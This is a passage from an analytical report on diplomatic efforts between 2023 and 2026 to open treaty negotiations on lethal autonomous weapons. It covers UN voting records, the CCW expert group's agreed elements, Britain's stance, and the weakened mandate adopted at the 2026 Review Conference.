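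In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked governments to declare at that autumn's First Committee session that they intended to start negotiations urgently. Several came close to doing so. Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed timetable. Belgium warned that stakeholders would lose confidence in the CCW if its parties failed to agree on a treaty mandate.

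On 29 October the committee approved a fourth resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. In the resolution, states asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This was the most direct request for negotiations the committee had yet approved, but "an instrument" could mean either a treaty or the voluntary guidelines that Russia and the United States preferred.

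### Why the votes did not open negotiations

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 22 December 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 November 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 December 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 December 2025 | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
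| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because the number of states taking part varied from 167 to 184. The committee votes of 2023 and 2026 are easy to compare, since 177 states took part in each. Support fell by only one vote, although the sponsors requested a report in 2023 and negotiations in 2026. This is good evidence that most governments were willing to go further than they had in 2023.

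The opposition changed more. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed the third nor abstained on it. The United States supported the 2023 text but opposed those of 2025 and 2026, even though the sponsors had weakened their 2024 text in response to American objections. Israel went from abstaining to voting against.

Some likely leaders of a separate process also became less prominent. In 2021 campaigners had hoped that Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway would lead one. All four co-sponsored the 2023 resolution, but Stop Killer Robots lists only New Zealand and Norway for 2024, and only New Zealand for 2025. None of the four opposed the resolutions or abstained in the full Assembly, so they may simply have been less keen to lead.

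None of the four resolutions opened treaty negotiations. The Assembly had convened a conference to negotiate the nuclear ban treaty, but on autonomous weapons states used their majority there to request a report, hold two days of consultations and then twice appeal to the CCW, whose parties could ignore the appeals. The decision on whether to negotiate a treaty therefore stayed with the CCW, which works by consensus.

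Supporters of a treaty might have had enough votes to start negotiations in the General Assembly. In December 2025, 170 states voted for or against the third resolution, so 86 votes would have been a simple majority and 114 a two-thirds majority. Human Rights Watch had counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty. But a government can want a treaty and still prefer to negotiate it in Geneva, with the main military powers taking part. No one has tested how many of those countries would vote for talks run by the Assembly.

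Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). By then states had almost no chance of concluding a treaty that year. In November the CCW parties agreed to work on rules until 2028 but did not firmly commit to making them binding, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

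## The case for keeping the talks in Geneva, and what the 2026 Review Conference decided

In November 2025 an MP asked the Foreign Office whether it supported negotiations in 2027 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Doughty (2025), the responsible minister, did not say yes or no in his answer, *Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", so that "its conclusions will have the most meaningful impact". Donaldson had treated the consensus rule as the CCW's main defect, but the minister counted it as a strength. Governments are more likely to follow rules they have agreed to, and the agreement of the governments building the weapons matters most.

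### Whether a treaty needs the major powers

Britain and Russia defended the CCW in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the British delegate called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise. The Russian delegate called it "the best possible platform" and said that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. But Russia also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. A government with those aims has good reason to prefer a forum where it holds a veto, regardless of the expertise there.

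The usual objection to moving the talks is that the resulting treaty would bind only states that do not build these weapons. According to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian disarmament official Alexander Kmentt told a parliamentary roundtable in London in February 2025 that some Western states hesitated to go ahead without China and Russia. But he said that waiting for everyone could do harm, because terrorist groups might soon be able to use such weapons. A treaty would not bind terrorists either. It could make the weapons harder for them to obtain if its members controlled exports, though the largest arms exporters might be among the states that stayed out.

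People who raise this objection also underestimate who might join. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate, and Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists more than a dozen NATO members among them. The 42 included France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all have large arms industries, and Finland, even though it was leaving the landmine treaty. Stop Killer Robots noted that some of the 42 had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

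However, these states offered to negotiate within the CCW, where Russia and the United States would take part. They did not promise to join a treaty that either country had rejected. Trager's doubt that countries would renounce a weapon an adversary may acquire applies to these states too. So a treaty made elsewhere could bind some countries able to build the weapons, but probably fewer than the list of 42 suggests.

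Doughty's description of the CCW as inclusive is also open to question. The CCW has 128 parties, compared with the General Assembly's 193 members. On the last day of the Review Conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because several non-member countries had been excluded from the negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

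### Existing law, definitions and the promise of autonomy

The British government argued in 2022 that international humanitarian law already provided a "framework for regulation", so a new legal instrument was unnecessary. In its reply, published by UNA-UK, the campaign accepted that existing law was a starting point but said almost a decade of international debate had shown it was insufficient.

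At the 2025 roundtable, Alexi Drew of the ICRC said that there was no gap in the law itself, but that states interpreted it differently, and this had led to permissive uses of the weapons. Drew thereby conceded part of the government's case. But these differences are also why a treaty could be useful, since two armies can both accept the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and still disagree about how long a drone may search for targets without supervision. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, which would leave such disagreements in place.

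Existing law does not address the campaign's moral objection to machines targeting people. When the Bishop of Oxford asked what ministers had done to assess the ethics of this, they replied only that they were aware of general concerns about misuse. They also declined to promise that a person would supervise every decision to kill, saying that people could exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance. The campaign accepts this form of control for missile defence, so the disagreement is mainly about using it for weapons that target people.

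In 2022 ministers also objected that, because states did not agree on definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems" and could impede legitimate research. The campaign called this a mischaracterisation, since one purpose of negotiating is to agree on definitions. It also accused ministers of inconsistency for wanting new legislation on autonomous ships in order to help innovation. That comparison is weak, because a law that lets companies operate autonomous ships has a different purpose from one that stops armies using certain weapons.

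Autonomy is nevertheless hard to define. At another Westminster roundtable in 2025, Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, explained that software aboard a vehicle and computers elsewhere may share the decisions that lead to an attack. UNA-UK reported that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch proposed regulating human control and accountability instead of listing technologies. Negotiators would then have less need to define every system, but they would have to say how much control is enough.

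The Ministry of Defence raised a different concern in its reply to the letter Donaldson and ten others sent in November 2020. It argued that Britain should welcome technology that could help forces comply with humanitarian law and so protect people who were not fighting. It said a treaty that hampered such technology would be "counterproductive". The ministry's published words include no example, but one would be a guided weapon that recognises a school bus and breaks off its attack.

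UNA-UK replied that a ban need not prevent protective technology, and asked the ministry to publish any research on how a treaty would affect such technology. The ministry's argument is a good one against a broad ban on autonomy, including the simpler ban Donaldson proposed in 2018. It is weaker against a two-tier treaty, which could allow software that cancels attacks while prohibiting weapons that select people to kill. To show that such a treaty would lead to more civilian deaths, the ministry would need evidence that the prohibited weapons protect civilians better than the alternatives.

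### Support for negotiations, and Britain's position

Since 2024 the expert group had worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of the 42 states that the draft was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' research arm, Automated Decision Research, records that other governments later took the same position. By the end of the group's final session in September 2026 the total had reached 76 states, according to Human Rights Watch.

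Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, compared with 39 of the original 42, so supporters of negotiations went from under a third of the parties to a majority in one year. A majority would have won an ordinary vote, but it made no formal difference under the consensus rule.

Britain was not among the 42, and so did not use this opportunity to support negotiations in Geneva. Four months earlier, at the New York consultations in May 2025, it had helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36 believes the statement was meant to stop states from taking the subject away from Geneva. In a November 2025 working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the rolling text, but as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations". It also regretted that the CCW's annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will, had dealt only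 with administrative and procedural matters.

By September 2026 the British delegate was looking forward to "a new mandate that builds on the results" of the expert group, but stressed the need to preserve consensus. On 22 October, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not back their statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The government's tone had softened since 2018, but it still would not commit to a treaty.

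### What the expert group agreed

The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus at the end of its last session, which ran into the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". They include:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system for the purposes of the CCW;
- restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law;
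- a requirement for human control and judgement, with some detail on how people should exercise them;
- measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, including a requirement that its effects can be understood in different circumstances; and
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The agreed description weakens Britain's 2022 objection, because a treaty based on these elements would no longer have to start with undefined systems. But the group adopted the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument, and the parties could still dispute the wording.

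Russia, the United States and some other countries obtained cuts to the text near the end. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer mentioned the weapons' design and development, or ethical considerations. It referred only to international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts had covered international law more broadly. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. These terms describe whether users can foresee what a system will do, rely on it, understand why it did something and reconstruct what happened. Without them, it may be harder to turn "human judgement" into a standard for testing particular weapons. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

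Even before these cuts, the elements lacked the campaign's central demand, a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning systems that target people. Article 36 had pointed this out in 2025 and thought it unlikely to change soon. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still urged states to use the text as a starting point and add the ban during negotiations. This was risky because countries that had just removed milder provisions by consensus would have the same power over the ban.

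### Competing plans for November

The expert group asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide what should happen next. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama already wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a later deadline and 30 days of negotiations, split evenly between 2027 and 2028.

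The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) described the US proposal as a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Docherty told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months, as long as the cluster-munition talks took. But those talks did not need American or Russian consent. Russia preferred open-ended discussions and, like the United States, favored voluntary guidelines over a protocol.

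Accounts of the British, French and German position conflict. In Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, all three resisted a new law and advocated a nonbinding agreement. The Science Diplomat described them as willing to negotiate without first settling the legal status of the result. The second account fits better with the record of France and Germany, which had joined statements supporting negotiations in September 2025 and October 2026. Britain had joined neither, so its record is compatible with both accounts.

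| Plan | Task | Timetable | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate | 25 days in 2027 | Protocol |
| Schialer | Negotiate | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | Protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany, per The Science Diplomat | Negotiate | Not specified | To be settled later |
| United States | Work towards an agreement | Five years | Nonbinding |
| Russia | Discuss | Open-ended | Voluntary guidelines at most |
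| Adopted on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument | Two years | Undecided |

All these plans kept the consensus rule, so Russia could have blocked even the seven countries' draft protocol in 2027.

### How the conference weakened the mandate

*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that, before the conference, diplomats expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observer organisations speak, which would have affected the European Union. Russia's obstruction began with procedure when it blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November.

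Support for a treaty was nevertheless broader than before. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the total at 98 halfway through the week. According to Bot Mutiny, China, Iran and Ukraine were among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. This is another reason to doubt that all the major powers will stay out of a treaty, although China had earlier wanted a definition narrow enough to exclude much of its own equipment.

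Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. Supporters of a treaty then settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and later without one.

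At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

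At the 2026 Review Conference, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. They left the expert group to recommend its legal form. The parties would still have to adopt the result at a later meeting, again by consensus.

Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering, but said that delegates from the other main opponent, the United States, had been looking for a statement everyone could accept. Løvold held both countries responsible for weakening the text. The accounts are compatible, since a delegation can negotiate in good faith and still insist on a non-binding result.

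### Whether this was progress

The parties can fairly claim some progress from one mandate to the next. In 2021 they told the expert group to work on "possible measures", and in 2023 on "a set of elements of an instrument". In 2026 they asked for the instrument itself and set a deadline. The mandate's verb may also matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted in 2024. But unlike the expert group, that committee knew it was writing a treaty.

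Officials emphasised the progress. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ministry had an interest in the conference's success because a Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, had presided over it. Thöni told AFP that the group would work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reported.

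Campaigners mostly criticised the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Verity Coyle, who had moved from Amnesty to Human Rights Watch, called it "disappointing". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that states were putting the problem off for two more years. Løvold's newsletter, which Lex International publishes, concluded that states would now have to pursue binding rules elsewhere.

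Before the conference, Løvold had reported the coalition's view that governments should refuse any mandate that left the outcome open. The governments that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway. Rejecting it could have left the expert group with no mandate at all, and not all of these governments were ready to start again in another forum.

The Guardian's headline said that the talks had collapsed. The attempt to obtain a treaty mandate did collapse, but the talks will continue until 2028. Their value depends partly on one's view of nonbinding rules. Before the conference, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers value declarations and guidance because these can influence how states behave and help prepare for later law. Blanchard thought that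 treating a treaty as the only success might hide points on which states agreed. The expert group's elements are some evidence for this view, since Russia and the United States accepted a requirement for human control. However, the text is nonbinding, and the two states accepted the requirement only after removing some of the terms that would have helped to enforce it.

The outcome also poses a problem for Doughty's argument. He expected consensus to give the CCW's conclusions more impact, but in November the major powers agreed only to continue a process, and they have not yet accepted any rule that would require them to give up a weapon.

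Supporters of a treaty have one way to start negotiations within the convention without consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 parties, and 70 governments had supported negotiations by September. Those governments have not said that they would use this procedure against Russian and American opposition. A single state might still be able to block a protocol at the conference, because Article 8 says that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980.
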